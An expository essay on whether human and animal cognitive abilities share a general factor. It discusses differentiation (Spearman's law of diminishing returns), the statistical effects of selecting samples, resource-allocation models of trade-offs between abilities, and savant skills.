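Results from chimpanzees conflict. Herrmann and colleagues gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and found two factors, neither general. Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 mostly similar tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found a general factor, which was still there when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. Herrmann's tasks did not produce a general factor in 105 two-year-old children either, so the tasks may have been bad at detecting one.

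The rodent figures of 30 to 40% look close to the human ones partly because the batteries are short. Five unrelated tests would give at least 20%. With five tests, a share of 38% means the average correlation is at most 0.225, about half the usual value in humans.

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, avoided this problem by averaging the correlations themselves. The mean of the 555 correlations was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), and they concluded that support for general intelligence in animals was relatively weak. Still, the correlations were significantly positive in all four mammal species and in five of the seven bird species. Five tests with an average correlation of 0.185 would give a first component that explains about 35% of the variance, so the two ways of summarising the evidence agree better than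 the conclusions drawn from them.

Animals' abilities may be more closely related than a correlation of 0.185 suggests, because many of the measurements are poor. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, found only weak correlations between most of its tasks, even though the tasks were similar. This would be expected if each task measured learning unreliably. The paper also notes that other studies typically tested fewer than 20 animals. With 20 animals, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant.

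Some of the correlation in animals may have little to do with thinking, because a hungry or bold animal may do better at every task that offers food. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, a 2024 study of dogs, finds a common factor but treats it as only a statistical construct until there is more evidence that it reflects general intelligence.

### Differences between species

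Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, compared primate species. They searched more than 4,000 articles, published over 75 years, for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food. They took reports of deception from an existing collection. They adjusted each species' counts for the number of articles published about it, since scientists have studied some species much more than others.

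Across 62 species, all ten correlations among the five behaviours were positive, ranging from 0.51 to 0.74. They averaged about 0.60, which is higher than in most human test batteries. One component accounted for 65% of the variance, or 53% after allowing for the resemblance between related species. Species that scored higher also tended to do better in laboratory tests. Their scores correlated at 0.6 with an index that Deaner et al. (2006) compiled from many kinds of task in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*.

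This comparison of primate species is more relevant to large differences in ability than any study of people. People differ from each other far less than lemurs differ from chimpanzees, and their test scores might rise together because of better health or schooling, which would explain little about why one kind of mind is much more capable than another. Primate species have also had millions of years to specialise, yet tool use and learning from others correlate at 0.69 across species. That correlation should be negative if becoming better at one had usually made a species worse at the other. Reader and colleagues also found that high scores had evolved independently at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes.

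Higher-scoring species also tended to have a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, relative to the rest of the brain. This fits the idea that species with more resources for thinking can improve at several things at once, although the extra brain tissue uses energy. The correlations do not show that improving one ability improves the others, because natural selection may have favoured several separate abilities in the same species, as Reader and colleagues acknowledge.

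The data are also limited to what scientists happened to see and publish, so they miss tool use that nobody observed. In an earlier, especially lopsided collection by Reader and Laland, chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans and capuchins accounted for 96% of recorded tool use, according to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*. A few exceptional groups can therefore have a large effect on the correlations. Observers may also be readier to see intelligence in an ape than in a lemur. Reader and colleagues got equivalent results without the great apes, which makes this bias a less likely explanation, but their sample still included capuchins.

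Tests that compare species directly have given less uniform results. *A Modular Mind?* describes an experiment in which long-tailed macaques and olive baboons differed in particular kinds of task, in a way that a general factor could not explain. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Herrmann's team found that young children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving the physical world, but the children did much better on social ones. Comparisons of two or three species can't establish an overall correlation, but they show that one species can be far ahead of another in some abilities and level with it in others.

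Reader and colleagues also had no measure of spatial memory. Burkart and colleagues point out that food-storing animals, especially birds, can have an excellent memory for places and times without being unusually good at other kinds of problem. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, cite such specialised skills as evidence against the idea that some species are smart in general.

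## Where do the correlations between human abilities weaken?

The typical correlation of 0.45 is an average over many people and many pairs of tests, and correlations are well below it in some groups and for some abilities. In the 1920s, Charles Spearman noticed that correlations were weaker among more able children. Twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.47 among 78 ordinary schoolchildren, compared with 0.78 among 22 children whom he labelled "defective". He called this the law of diminishing returns and compared *g* to fuel, since each extra measure of fuel does less for an engine than the one before. The reasoning, as Tucker-Drob (2009) explains in *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span*, is that a shortage of general resources holds back every kind of thinking, but once people have enough of them, more specialised resources set the limit.

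Psychologists now use the term "differentiation" for this weakening of correlations at higher levels of ability. Detterman and Daniel revived interest in it in 1989. They took the people whose scores had set the norms for two Wechsler intelligence tests, one for adults and one for children, and divided them into five groups by ability. The average correlation between subtests fell from about 0.7 in the lowest groups, with IQs below 78, to about 0.4 in the highest, with IQs above 122.

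### How large is the effect?

*Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies published over a century and found that, on average, correlations and *g* loadings fell as ability rose. The individual studies disagree, though, and only a little more than half of them directly confirmed Spearman's law (Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues, *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, 2021). *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (Moritz Breit and colleagues, 2022) reviewed only methodologically sound studies, covering 264,300 people, and most of the results supported differentiation.

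Estimates of how much the correlations weaken at higher ability vary widely. Older studies usually split people into a high-ability and a low-ability group and compared how much of the variance in test scores one factor accounted for in each. This share was higher in the low-ability group, by about 2 percentage points among Spanish university applicants, 12 points among Spanish adults in general, and 23 points (52% against 29%) in an American sample aged 2 to 95. A study of twins aged 49 to 92 found no difference.

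Tucker-Drob avoided splitting people into groups. He used scores on seven broad abilities from 6,273 Americans aged 4 to 101 and let the relationship with *g* bend:

score = a + λ₁g + λ₂g² + e

Here *g* is a person's distance from the average on the general factor, in standard deviations, and *e* is whatever is specific to that ability. (The full model also adjusts for age.) The ability rises steadily with *g* if λ₂ is zero, and rises more slowly at higher *g* if λ₂ is negative. The slope at any point is λ₁ + 2λ₂g. For adults' fluid reasoning, λ₁ was 17.8 and λ₂ was −3.2. An extra standard deviation of *g* therefore goes with about 27 more points of fluid reasoning among people 1.5 standard deviations below average, but only 8 more among people 1.5 above.

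Tucker-Drob estimated λ₂ for each ability in schoolchildren, college students and other adults. All 21 estimates were negative, but only 11 were statistically significant. *g* accounted for 20 to 45 percentage points less of the variance at the 93rd percentile than at the 7th.

The largest recent analysis suggests a smaller effect, at least in young people. *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age* pools the scores of 42,207 German children and adolescents and reports an average λ₂ of −0.046, with test scores in standard deviations. Tucker-Drob's results for schoolchildren average −0.044 in the same units. His adult results average about −0.13, but the adults probably varied more in ability, which makes the two groups hard to compare. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (Breit and colleagues,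 2025) also reports differentiation at every age in the norms for the German Wechsler tests, with especially large effects in young adults. Petrova (2026) writes in *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* that the effect grew sharply from the middle teens to the late twenties.

With a λ₂ of −0.046, a test's loading falls by about 0.09 for each standard deviation increase in *g*. A loading of 0.67 for average people would be about 0.85 two standard deviations below average and 0.49 two standard deviations above. If groups at these three levels each varied in *g* as much as the general population does, and nothing else about the tests changed, two such tests would correlate at 0.45 in the average group, 0.57 in the lower group and 0.30 in the higher group.

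Very able people should therefore be less likely to beat one another on every test. If ten tests correlate at 0.57, one of two randomly chosen people would beat the other on all ten about 23% of the time. At 0.30 the figure is 7%, so who comes out ahead will more often depend on how the tests are weighted.

### Could the tests produce the effect?

A test made mostly of easy questions can create the appearance of differentiation. The most able people answer nearly everything correctly, so their scores bunch together and reveal little about how they differ. Tucker-Drob showed this with simulated scores, and also showed that too many hard questions can create the opposite pattern. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, found that when researchers compare a high group with a low one, even an amount of skew in the scores that most of them would consider harmless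 can mimic differentiation or reverse it.

Someone who is ill, bored or confused by the language will do worse on every test in the battery. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) simulated scores with disturbances like these, which affected some people more than others, and found stronger correlations among the low scorers.

Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, removed the skew from British twins' scores before comparing the lower- and higher-scoring halves of the sample. At ages 7, 9 and 10, the first principal component still explained more variance in the lower half, but most differences were not statistically significant.

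If easy tests cause the problem, harder tests should reduce it. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, compared tests to weights in a lifting competition. Moderate weights separate weak people from average ones, but only heavy weights separate strong people from each other. They gave 15-year-old boys four tests involving hidden figures, tones and letters, and then made them do two at once. The tests shared more variance among the 25 high-ability boys than among the 20 low-ability boys, which is the reverse of Spearman's law. Groups this small can't outweigh samples of thousands, but the result suggests that test difficulty matters.

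Tucker-Drob guarded against these problems. He used Rasch scaling, which is meant to make a given distance on the scale mean the same at every level. On his scale, a person whose ability is 10 points above a question's difficulty has a 75% chance of answering it correctly, whether the question is easy or hard. He also got similar results using only people within one standard deviation of the average, who are far from any floor or ceiling.

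Korneev and colleagues are less confident about the newer statistical methods. They applied one to several simulated sets of scores, only one of which had real differentiation, and could not clearly distinguish that set from the others. Rasch scaling doesn't correct for illness or low motivation. The effect is probably real, since it appears across many tests and in carefully scaled data, but Spearman's drop from 0.78 to 0.47 is a poor estimate of its size.

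### Selecting people weakens correlations

Correlations also shrink when a sample contains only similar people, even without any differentiation. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.50 in the general population, and a researcher tests only people more than two standard deviations above average on the first, about one person in 44. Within this group, someone one population standard deviation higher on the first ability is still, on average, half a population standard deviation higher on the second. But the correlation is weaker because people in the group differ much less on the first ability, with a standard deviation of about 0.34 instead of 1, while the other causes of differences in the second ability are just as strong.

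If *k* is the new standard deviation divided by the old one, the new correlation is

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

With r = 0.50 and k = 0.34, this gives 0.19. The same formula works for other ways of choosing people:

| People kept, by their score on the first ability | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.33 |
| Bottom half | 0.33 |
| Within one standard deviation of average | 0.30 |
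| More than two standard deviations above average | 0.19 |
| More than two standard deviations below average | 0.19 |

Selecting people from a narrow range of ability therefore weakens correlations equally at the top and bottom, whereas differentiation weakens them only at the top. The IQ cutoffs for Detterman and Daniel's lowest and highest groups, 78 and 122, were equally far from the average of 100, so selection alone cannot explain why correlations were so much higher in the lowest group.

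Comparing able people with everyone else can be misleading because selecting people by ability can itself weaken correlations. In one of Korneev and colleagues' simulations, tests of different abilities correlated at about 0.57. Removing the top-scoring 28% of the simulated people cut this to 0.33, although the simulation contained no differentiation. A weak correlation among physicists or chess masters is therefore poor evidence that abilities are less closely related at high levels.

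### Uneven profiles among the very able

Selecting people for a high score in one ability also makes uneven profiles common. If maths and verbal ability correlate at 0.50, we would expect a girl three standard deviations above average in maths to be only 1.5 above average in verbal ability. About 72% of people with her maths score will have a verbal score more than one standard deviation away from it, compared with about 25% of people with an average maths score. An outstanding score in one subject thus usually comes with a lower score in another, even if there is no trade-off between the two abilities.

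Psychologists call a person's relative strength in one ability over another "tilt". David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and colleagues have studied it in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971 and follows people who did exceptionally well on the SAT, an American university entrance test, by the age of 13. *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2007) reports on 2,409 of them over more than 25 years. Ability level was the sum of their maths and verbal scores, and tilt was the maths score minus the verbal score. People with higher ability levels tended to achieve more, and tilt predicted the field they achieved it in. Those who were relatively stronger in maths were more likely to get patents or academic posts in science and engineering, while those who were relatively stronger verbally were more likely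 to publish novels or get posts in the humanities. Children could qualify with a high score on either part of the test, which would have brought in many with uneven profiles.

Tilt can predict careers well because it carries information that the total score leaves out. If *x* and *y* are a person's distances from the average in maths and verbal ability, the total is x + y and the tilt is x − y. Their product is x² − y². When maths and verbal scores are equally spread out, this product averages zero across people, so tilt does not correlate with the total.

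Thomas Coyle and colleagues found in 2014 that tilt also predicts what ordinary American students choose to study at university. Those with a maths tilt tended to choose science and engineering. A stronger maths tilt also went with lower verbal ability, which Coyle interprets as a sign that people invest time in one subject at the expense of the other. He may be right, but this correlation is weak evidence, because subtracting the verbal score from the maths score builds in a negative relationship, much as removing the general factor from a set of tests does. If maths and verbal scores correlate at +0.50, tilt must correlate at −0.50 with the verbal score.

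*Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) offers better evidence of investment. It uses the scores of 17,979 American children tested up to seven times between the start of kindergarten and the end of fifth grade, and separates what each test shared with all the others from what it shared only with tests of the same subject. A separate mathematical ability accounted for almost none of the variance in maths scores at the start, but about 14% by fifth grade. The maths tests' loading on *g* fell only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.84. School seems to have given children distinct strengths in maths without making maths much less dependent on general ability.

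### Faces and musical pitch

A few abilities correlate only weakly with the rest even in ordinary samples. The best-known is face recognition. In a 2010 twin study, *Human face recognition ability is specific and highly heritable*, Wilmer and colleagues found that memory for faces correlated at 0.26 with memory for abstract art and at only 0.17 with memory for pairs of words. Identical twins' scores on the face test correlated at 0.70, so these low figures can't be explained by the test measuring mostly noise. In 2016, Gignac and colleagues found a somewhat higher correlation, 0.34, between face recognition and general intelligence. Some people with otherwise normal intelligence have trouble recognising even their own relatives, a condition called developmental prosopagnosia.

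The evidence on musical pitch is less consistent. Spearman found strong correlations with school subjects, but Visser found no significant ones with general ability. In one of Fogarty and Stankov's tests, boys identified which note had changed when a short sequence of tones was repeated. Their scores correlated at 0.43 with a set of school aptitude tests. However, the sample left out boys of middling ability, which inflates correlations, the opposite effect to a narrow range. Correcting for this by running the formula above in reverse gives roughly 0.3 for boys in general.

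In another of their tests with tones, the boys heard three tones, then heard them again in a different order and had to work out the new order. Scores on this test correlated at 0.73 with the aptitude tests, or about 0.6 after the same adjustment. These figures are imprecise because there were only 45 boys, but the gap suggests that a musical task can be closely tied to general ability if it requires people to hold information in mind and rearrange it.

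### Independence and opposition

A correlation near zero shows that two abilities are independent, and only a negative one would suggest that people who are better at one tend to be worse at the other. Memory for faces has a correlation with other abilities between zero and the usual 0.45, so it is partly independent of them, and there is no sign that people who remember faces well reason worse.

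In a small study, a weak negative correlation could look like no correlation. If ten abilities traded off completely, so that everyone had the same total, the average correlation between them would be only −0.11. A study needs about 630 people to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation that weak from zero. Visser's study had 200 people, too few to rule out a slight tradeoff involving music or physical coordination.

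On the German estimate of differentiation, a typical loading is still about 0.49 at two standard deviations above average. Abilities at that level are more independent than usual, but people who are better at one still tend to be better at others. Fogarty and Stankov point out that positive correlations are unavoidable at the very bottom of the ability range, because a brain that hardly works will do everything badly. No comparable limit forces abilities to correlate among very able people. The correlations at the top, though weaker, are therefore better evidence that strength in one ability doesn't come with weakness in another than the correlations at the bottom are.

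## Can abilities trade off and still correlate positively?

Abilities can trade off and still correlate positively if people differ enough in the resources they have to divide among them. A family that spends more of its money on its house has less left for cars. Yet families with big houses tend to own more cars, because rich families can afford more of both. Biologists sometimes call this the car-house paradox. Zuk, Bryant and colleagues use it in *Trade-offs in Parasitology, Evolution and Behavior* to explain why a trade-off within every animal may not show up when biologists compare one animal with another.

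Mental abilities could work the same way, because people with more free time, better health or a brain that learns faster may do better than others in several subjects, even when time spent on one leaves less for the rest.

### Acquiring resources and dividing them

The biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong put this argument into mathematical form in 1986. Their model separates how much of a resource an individual acquires from how the individual divides it. Suppose each person has an amount of resource R, puts a fraction p of it into ability A and puts the rest into ability B:

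A = pR

B = (1 − p)R

The two abilities always add up to R, so anyone whose R stays the same can gain a point of A only by losing a point of B. A person with 80 units who puts 55% into A gets 44 for A and 36 for B. A second person with 120 units who puts only 45% into A gets 54 for A and 66 for B, and so is better at both.

To see what happens across many people, we need the covariance of A and B, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It has the same sign as the correlation. Assume that p averages one half and is independent of R, so that people with more resources don't divide them differently. The average of AB is then the average of p(1 − p) times the average of R². The average of p(1 − p) is 1/4 − var(p), and the average of R² is mean(R)² + var(R). A and B each average half of mean(R), so the product of their averages is mean(R)²/4. Subtracting it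 leaves

cov(A, B) = var(R)/4 − var(p)(mean(R)² + var(R))

Differences in people's resources make the covariance of A and B more positive, and differences in how people divide those resources make it more negative. The covariance is the resource term minus the division term, and A and B each have a variance equal to the sum of the two terms. The correlation is the covariance divided by that variance.

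Suppose R averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The first term is then 100, and the second is 10,400 times the variance of p. If p has a standard deviation of 0.05, the second term is 26 and the correlation is 74/126, or about +0.59. With larger differences in p, the correlation changes sign:

| Standard deviation of p | Share that about two thirds of people put into A | Correlation between A and B |
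|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45–55% | +0.59 |
| 0.10 | 40–60% | −0.02 |
| 0.15 | 35–65% | −0.40 |

Everyone in all three rows faces the same strict tradeoff. The sign of the correlation depends on whether people vary more, relative to the average, in their resources or in how they divide them. In the middle row, the standard deviation is about 20% of the average for both, so the two effects nearly cancel.

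A tradeoff is even harder to detect in a large battery of tests, because a gain in one ability is spread as small losses across all the others. Suppose people divide R among ten abilities, and each ability's share averages 10% across people. If each share has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, proportionally the same as in the bottom row of the table, the correlation is +0.22, compared with −0.40 in that row. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the correlation is +0.43, close to the typical figure for human tests. A positive manifold of ordinary strength can therefore occur even if abilities strictly trade off within every person.

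The correlations across primate species are open to the same interpretation, since differences in brain size could hide competition between abilities.

### A hidden cost in birds

Biologists have found traits that trade off but still correlate positively across individuals. Raising chicks takes energy that a parent bird could otherwise use to stay alive, yet comparisons between individuals often don't show that birds that raise more chicks die sooner. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* (2024) cites one meta-analysis that found little or no evidence of tradeoffs between individuals, and another that found a positive genetic correlation between survival and other traits, such as those involved in reproduction. One possible explanation is that some individuals acquire more resources than others.

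Experiments can avoid the problem by moving newly hatched chicks from one nest to another. Zuk and colleagues describe one such experiment on great tits by Richner and colleagues. Males with enlarged broods brought food more often, and their rate of malaria infection was more than double that of males with normal or reduced broods. The trade-off would have been hard to detect without the experiment, because in nature the heavily infected birds are often those that reproduce less successfully. It isn't clear why these males were infected more often. They may have had less energy to fight infection, or they may have met more of the insects that carry malaria.

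Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival*, combined 58 estimates from experiments like this with 20 from birds left alone, and found opposite effects. They estimated that adding a sixth chick to a brood of five lowers the parents' odds of surviving the year by about 5%, while parents that naturally lay six eggs instead of five have odds about 8% higher. The confidence intervals are wide, and each effect differed significantly from zero only when Winder and colleagues measured the change in proportion to the species' usual clutch. The difference between the two effects was significant however they measured it.

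The natural pattern might have another cause. Birds close to death may lay fewer eggs, so small clutches would go with low survival even if all the birds started with equal resources.

This is good evidence that a positive correlation can hide a tradeoff, but the tradeoff was small. When Winder and colleagues projected its effect over whole lifetimes, it made little difference unless birds had to raise more chicks than is normal for their species. But the tradeoff is strong across bird species, and those that lay large clutches tend to live shorter lives. So a correlation within one species can be a poor predictor of the correlation between species.

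### Negative correlations without a tradeoff

Removing the general factor from a set of test scores usually makes the remaining correlations negative, even if no abilities compete. Negative correlations found this way are therefore not enough to show a hidden tradeoff.

Suppose a person takes K tests, and we subtract their average score from each. The remainders show where the person is relatively strong or weak, and they always add up to zero. If everyone's remainders have the same total, and the remainders vary equally, their correlations must average

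−1/(K − 1)

A perfect tradeoff in which everyone has the same total ability would give the same figure, but here the subtraction has produced it. With two tests, the correlation is always −1. If someone scores 12 and 10, subtracting their average of 11 leaves +1 and −1, and no pair of scores could leave two positive remainders.

Psychologists call scores "ipsative" when each person's scores add up to the same total. *Factor Analysis of Ipsative Measures* (Dunlap and Cornwell, 1994) shows that such scores also produce artificial factors, with some tests at one end and the rest at the other. A researcher could easily mistake these for a real opposition between, say, verbal and spatial ability.

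The problem also affects more complicated methods of estimating general ability. In *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017) studied the correlations that remain between test questions after removing the ability the test measures. These correlations average below zero even when nothing else links the questions. Christensen and colleagues recommend comparing each correlation with the average, and simulating data without extra links to see how much the correlations differ from that average by chance.

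Estimating general ability from a separate battery avoids forcing the remainders to add up to zero, but it changes the correlations to expect when there are no tradeoffs. Suppose every pair of tests correlates at 0.45 because of one general ability, and no abilities compete. Removing the average of ten tests from those same tests leaves correlations of −0.11 between them. Removing the average of ten *other* tests leaves correlations of about +0.08, because that average measures general ability imperfectly and so doesn't remove all of it. Both correlations result from how general ability was estimated, so neither is evidence for or against tradeoffs.

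A similar problem can arise in brain imaging, where researchers sometimes remove the signal that the whole brain shares to reduce noise. *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* describes modelling studies in which removing this signal created negative correlations that were not there before. In real scans, it is unclear which negative correlations, if any, are artificial.

Research on tilt is also vulnerable. Sorjonen, Melin and Nilsonne (2025), in *Still spurious*, give the correlation between a tilt, X − Y, and some third score Z, when X and Y vary equally:

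r = (r(X,Z) − r(Y,Z)) / √(2(1 − r(X,Y)))

Suppose maths and verbal scores correlate at 0.50, and a second maths test correlates at 0.70 with the first maths test and 0.45 with the verbal test. Maths tilt, the first maths score minus the verbal score, will correlate at +0.25 with the second maths test. This happens simply because the two maths tests resemble each other more than the second maths test resembles the verbal one, so it isn't necessarily evidence for Coyle's suggestion that people invest in one subject at the other's expense. Sorjonen and colleagues point out that Coyle's reasoning would also imply that some American states invested in births and others in deaths.

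They accept that people face tradeoffs. Time spent practising the violin can't be spent on long-distance running, and they say that whether the two skills correlate positively "is not material to the tradeoff".

### What would reveal a tradeoff

Comparing individuals with equal resources can reveal a tradeoff. In the model, A and B correlate at −1 among people with the same R, whatever the correlation in the whole population. Fig trees and the wasps that pollinate them are a real example. The wasps' larvae grow inside flowers that could otherwise have made seeds, so figs that produce more wasps should produce fewer seeds. *Proximate Drivers of Migration and Dispersal in Wing-Monomorphic Insects* reports that this tradeoff appears only after researchers control for the figs' resources.

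This is harder to do with minds because nobody knows how to measure R. A person's total test score can't substitute for it, because scores among people with the same total will show negative correlations whether or not the abilities compete. The resource needs a separate measure, such as hours of study. But even among students who study for the same number of hours, differences in health or teaching could raise or lower all their abilities together and hide a tradeoff. Following one person over time doesn't fully solve the problem either, since a bad night's sleep can lower every score at once.

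Intervening on one ability is usually more informative. If someone with 100 units of resources moves from an even split to putting 55% into A, A rises from 50 to 55 and B falls from 50 to 45. A randomised experiment could detect that fall without measuring anyone's resources, as long as the intervention doesn't change them. If the intervention also raised the total to 110 units, A would rise to 60.5 and B would fall only to 49.5. A training programme that also improved people's sleep or motivation might have this effect.

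Comparing people who happen to have had different training gives weaker evidence. In *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, Del Giudice and Crespi (2018) discuss a study by Maguire and colleagues that compared London taxi drivers, who memorise the city's layout, with bus drivers, who follow fixed routes. One part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, was larger in the taxi drivers, but they were worse at learning new spatial information. Their training may have impaired this learning, but nobody assigned the drivers to their jobs at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

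Experiments can also change more than researchers intend. McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues (2026), in *Trade‐offs in avian parental care*, combined 313 estimates from 62 studies that changed the size of birds' broods. Parents responded more strongly to losing chicks than to gaining them. This might reflect how the benefits and drawbacks of care change with effort, but parents might also take missing chicks as a sign of a nearby predator. Harm to parents can also take time to appear. Winder and colleagues mention a study of jackdaws in which larger broods harmed the parents only when researchers enlarged them several years in a row, although the study had no comparison group with a single enlarged brood. A short experiment that finds no harm is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

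### Limits of the model

The assumption that p is independent of R is often unrealistic. *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?* calls it too restrictive for the variety of ways animals divide their energy. Suppose people with 80, 100 and 120 units put 40%, 50% and 60% of them into A. Their scores on A are 32, 50 and 72, but their scores on B are 48, 50 and 48. People with more resources are much better at A and no better at B, so the correlation is close to zero even though resources differ widely. If the share going to A rose any faster with resources, the correlation could be negative even if everyone with the same resources divided them in the same way.

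If more able people divide their efforts less evenly, that might partly explain why correlations weaken at high ability. Del Giudice and Crespi suggest that this weakening may be the closest human parallel to the tradeoff between generalist and specialist animals, but they say psychologists have not studied such tradeoffs much in people. Spearman's comparison of *g* to fuel would explain the weakening without any competition between abilities.

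The model also assumes that using the resource for one ability leaves less for others. Hours and calories work like this, and so might computing power in an AI system. Knowledge often doesn't, because using it for one task doesn't use it up. The more that abilities draw on shared resources like knowledge, the less one has to decline when another improves.

Extra resources may also change the tradeoff itself. Del Giudice and Crespi distinguish between a third factor that raises two competing properties without changing the tradeoff between them, and one that makes the tradeoff less severe. A better diet, for example, might allow nerve signals to be both faster and more accurate. In most of the cases they discuss, it isn't clear from the evidence which of the two is happening.

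The model doesn't show that abilities compete. Two abilities that never compete but have 59% of their variance in common will also correlate at +0.59, as in the top row of the table. The model can produce positive, zero or negative correlations, so finding any of these doesn't confirm it. Anyone who thinks the positive manifold masks a tradeoff needs separate evidence of the tradeoff and an estimate of its size, which was small in the birds.

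## Do savant skills and other narrow talents come at the cost of general ability?

Savants are the best-known candidates for a tradeoff between narrow talent and general ability. A savant skill is an outstanding narrow skill in a person with a developmental or acquired disability. Writers such as Erik Hoel have taken savants as a sign that exceptional strength in one area reduces ability in others. Pring describes Nadia, an autistic girl with no language and poor comprehension, who developed an exceptional ability to draw at three and a half.

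According to Snyder (2009), in *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, most savant skills fall into five areas: art, music, mathematics, mechanical or spatial skills, and calendar calculation (working out the day of the week for a given date). Savants also often remember a great deal of detail without understanding it. Snyder retells an account of autistic twins who saw matches fall on the floor and instantly said, in unison, that there were 111. Calendar calculation is famous but seems fairly rare. In *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, 26 autistic participants reported an exceptional memory and 16 reported artistic skill, but only 3 reported calendar calculation.

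### Are savant skills more common at low IQs?

About half of savants are autistic, and 10 to 30% of autistic people have a savant skill, according to *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* (Daniel and Menashe, 2020). Estimates depend heavily on the definition. In Rimland's 1978 postal survey, parents of 540 autistic people reported special abilities in 9.8% of them. In 2009 Howlin and colleagues found outstanding skills in 28.5% of 137 autistic people, using parents' reports and unusually high scores on parts of an IQ test. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* (Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron, 2014) found a higher rate, 62.6% of 254 people, partly because it included skills that people had since lost.

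If these skills reduced general ability, they should be more common among autistic people with lower IQs. Most of the evidence suggests the opposite. Meilleur and colleagues counted a skill only if it was above both the person's own general level and the level expected for their age. People with such a skill had an average IQ of about 90, compared with about 80 for those without one. In an earlier study by Rapin, parents reported an unusually good memory in 71% of the more able autistic children and 44% of the less able ones. Howlin and colleagues found no talents in people with a non-verbal IQ below 50. Simply Psychology's *Identification Of Exceptional Skills In Autistic Children* summarises a more recent study that found no significant relationship between exceptional skills and intellectual disability. Parents may overlook skills in a child who can hardly communicate, so the true relationship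 between skills and IQ could be weaker than the reports suggest. However, none of these studies found that skills became more common as IQ fell.

A looser definition can reverse the result. Meilleur and colleagues also tested how well 43 autistic people could tell musical pitches apart and copy patterns with coloured blocks. This time they recorded a "peak" whenever someone scored at least one standard deviation above their own IQ, and peaks were more common at lower IQs. This is mostly arithmetic, because people with lower IQs need a lower score to have a peak. If a test correlates with IQ in the usual way, at 0.45, about 31% of people with an IQ of 85 will have a peak on it, compared with 13% at an IQ of 100 and 4% at 115, even with no tradeoff between the talent and general ability.

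### Who gets called a savant

Even if drawing and general ability correlated positively, some people would be excellent at drawing and poor at most other things. In a country of 60 million people, about 81,000 would be at least three standard deviations above average in drawing. If the correlation were 0.3, about 75 of them would also be at least two standard deviations below average in general ability. We would call those 75 people savants and the others gifted. Treffert (2014) notes that the most outstanding savants have skills that would get an unimpaired person called a prodigy or genius.

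Savants by definition have both a skill and a disability, however the two are related in the population, so we cannot tell from a collection of savants whether the skill requires the disability. We would also need to know how often people without a disability have the same skill.

An exceptional narrow talent evidently doesn't have to come with a serious weakness. The children in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth were exceptional at maths or verbal reasoning without being impaired at everything else. Competitors in memory championships can memorise the order of a shuffled pack of cards, often by imagining the cards along a familiar route, and ordinary students have learned to repeat very long strings of digits after enough practice. Luria's patient Shereshevskii, who was known for his memory, did have trouble recognising faces.

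Selection does not explain everything about savants. Autistic people make up half of all savants but only a small minority of the population, so autism must have some connection with these skills. In the tests of pitch and block patterns, 57.5% of the autistic participants had a peak, compared with 13.2% of the others. Some of this gap comes from the autistic group's lower IQs. But the autistic participants were also better at telling pitches apart than people with equal scores on a non-verbal reasoning test, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. Something about autism probably helps with certain skills. It need not be low general ability, since savant skills are, if anything, more common among autistic people with higher IQs.

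### Attention to detail and practice

Many researchers think autistic people pay more attention to parts than to wholes. This would help with copying a pattern of blocks, where ignoring the overall shape is useful, and perhaps with drawing and with recognising notes. However, Meilleur and colleagues found no significant link between musical talent and a peak in pitch discrimination, or between drawing talent and a peak in the block task. With about 40 people, they could easily have missed a link, but unusually sharp perception does not seem to be enough to produce a talent.

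Practice may also contribute to savant skills. *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants with autism* (2017) attributes these skills to obsessive interests, focused attention, and good working memory and analytic skills. The child savants in that study did much better on working memory than other children, which would be odd if developing their skills had weakened their general thinking. In the larger part of Meilleur and colleagues' study, 28% of children aged 2 to 5 had a talent, compared with 78% of people aged 14 or over. This fits the idea that skills take years to develop, although the researchers counted any talent a person had ever had, and older people have had longer to show one.

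If practice explains savant skills, they mainly take time to acquire, as playing the violin does. That does not imply that being good at calendar calculation makes a brain worse at conversation.

### Snyder's brain-stimulation experiments

Allan Snyder thinks a trade-off between savant skills and general ability is built into the brain. He argues that everyone has latent savant skills. To recognise a horse, the brain must first work out the edges, angles and shading, but we are normally aware only of the concept "horse". Concepts speed up decisions, and Snyder thinks the brain suppresses the details behind them. He argues that this suppression has failed in savants, giving them "privileged access" to the less-processed information.

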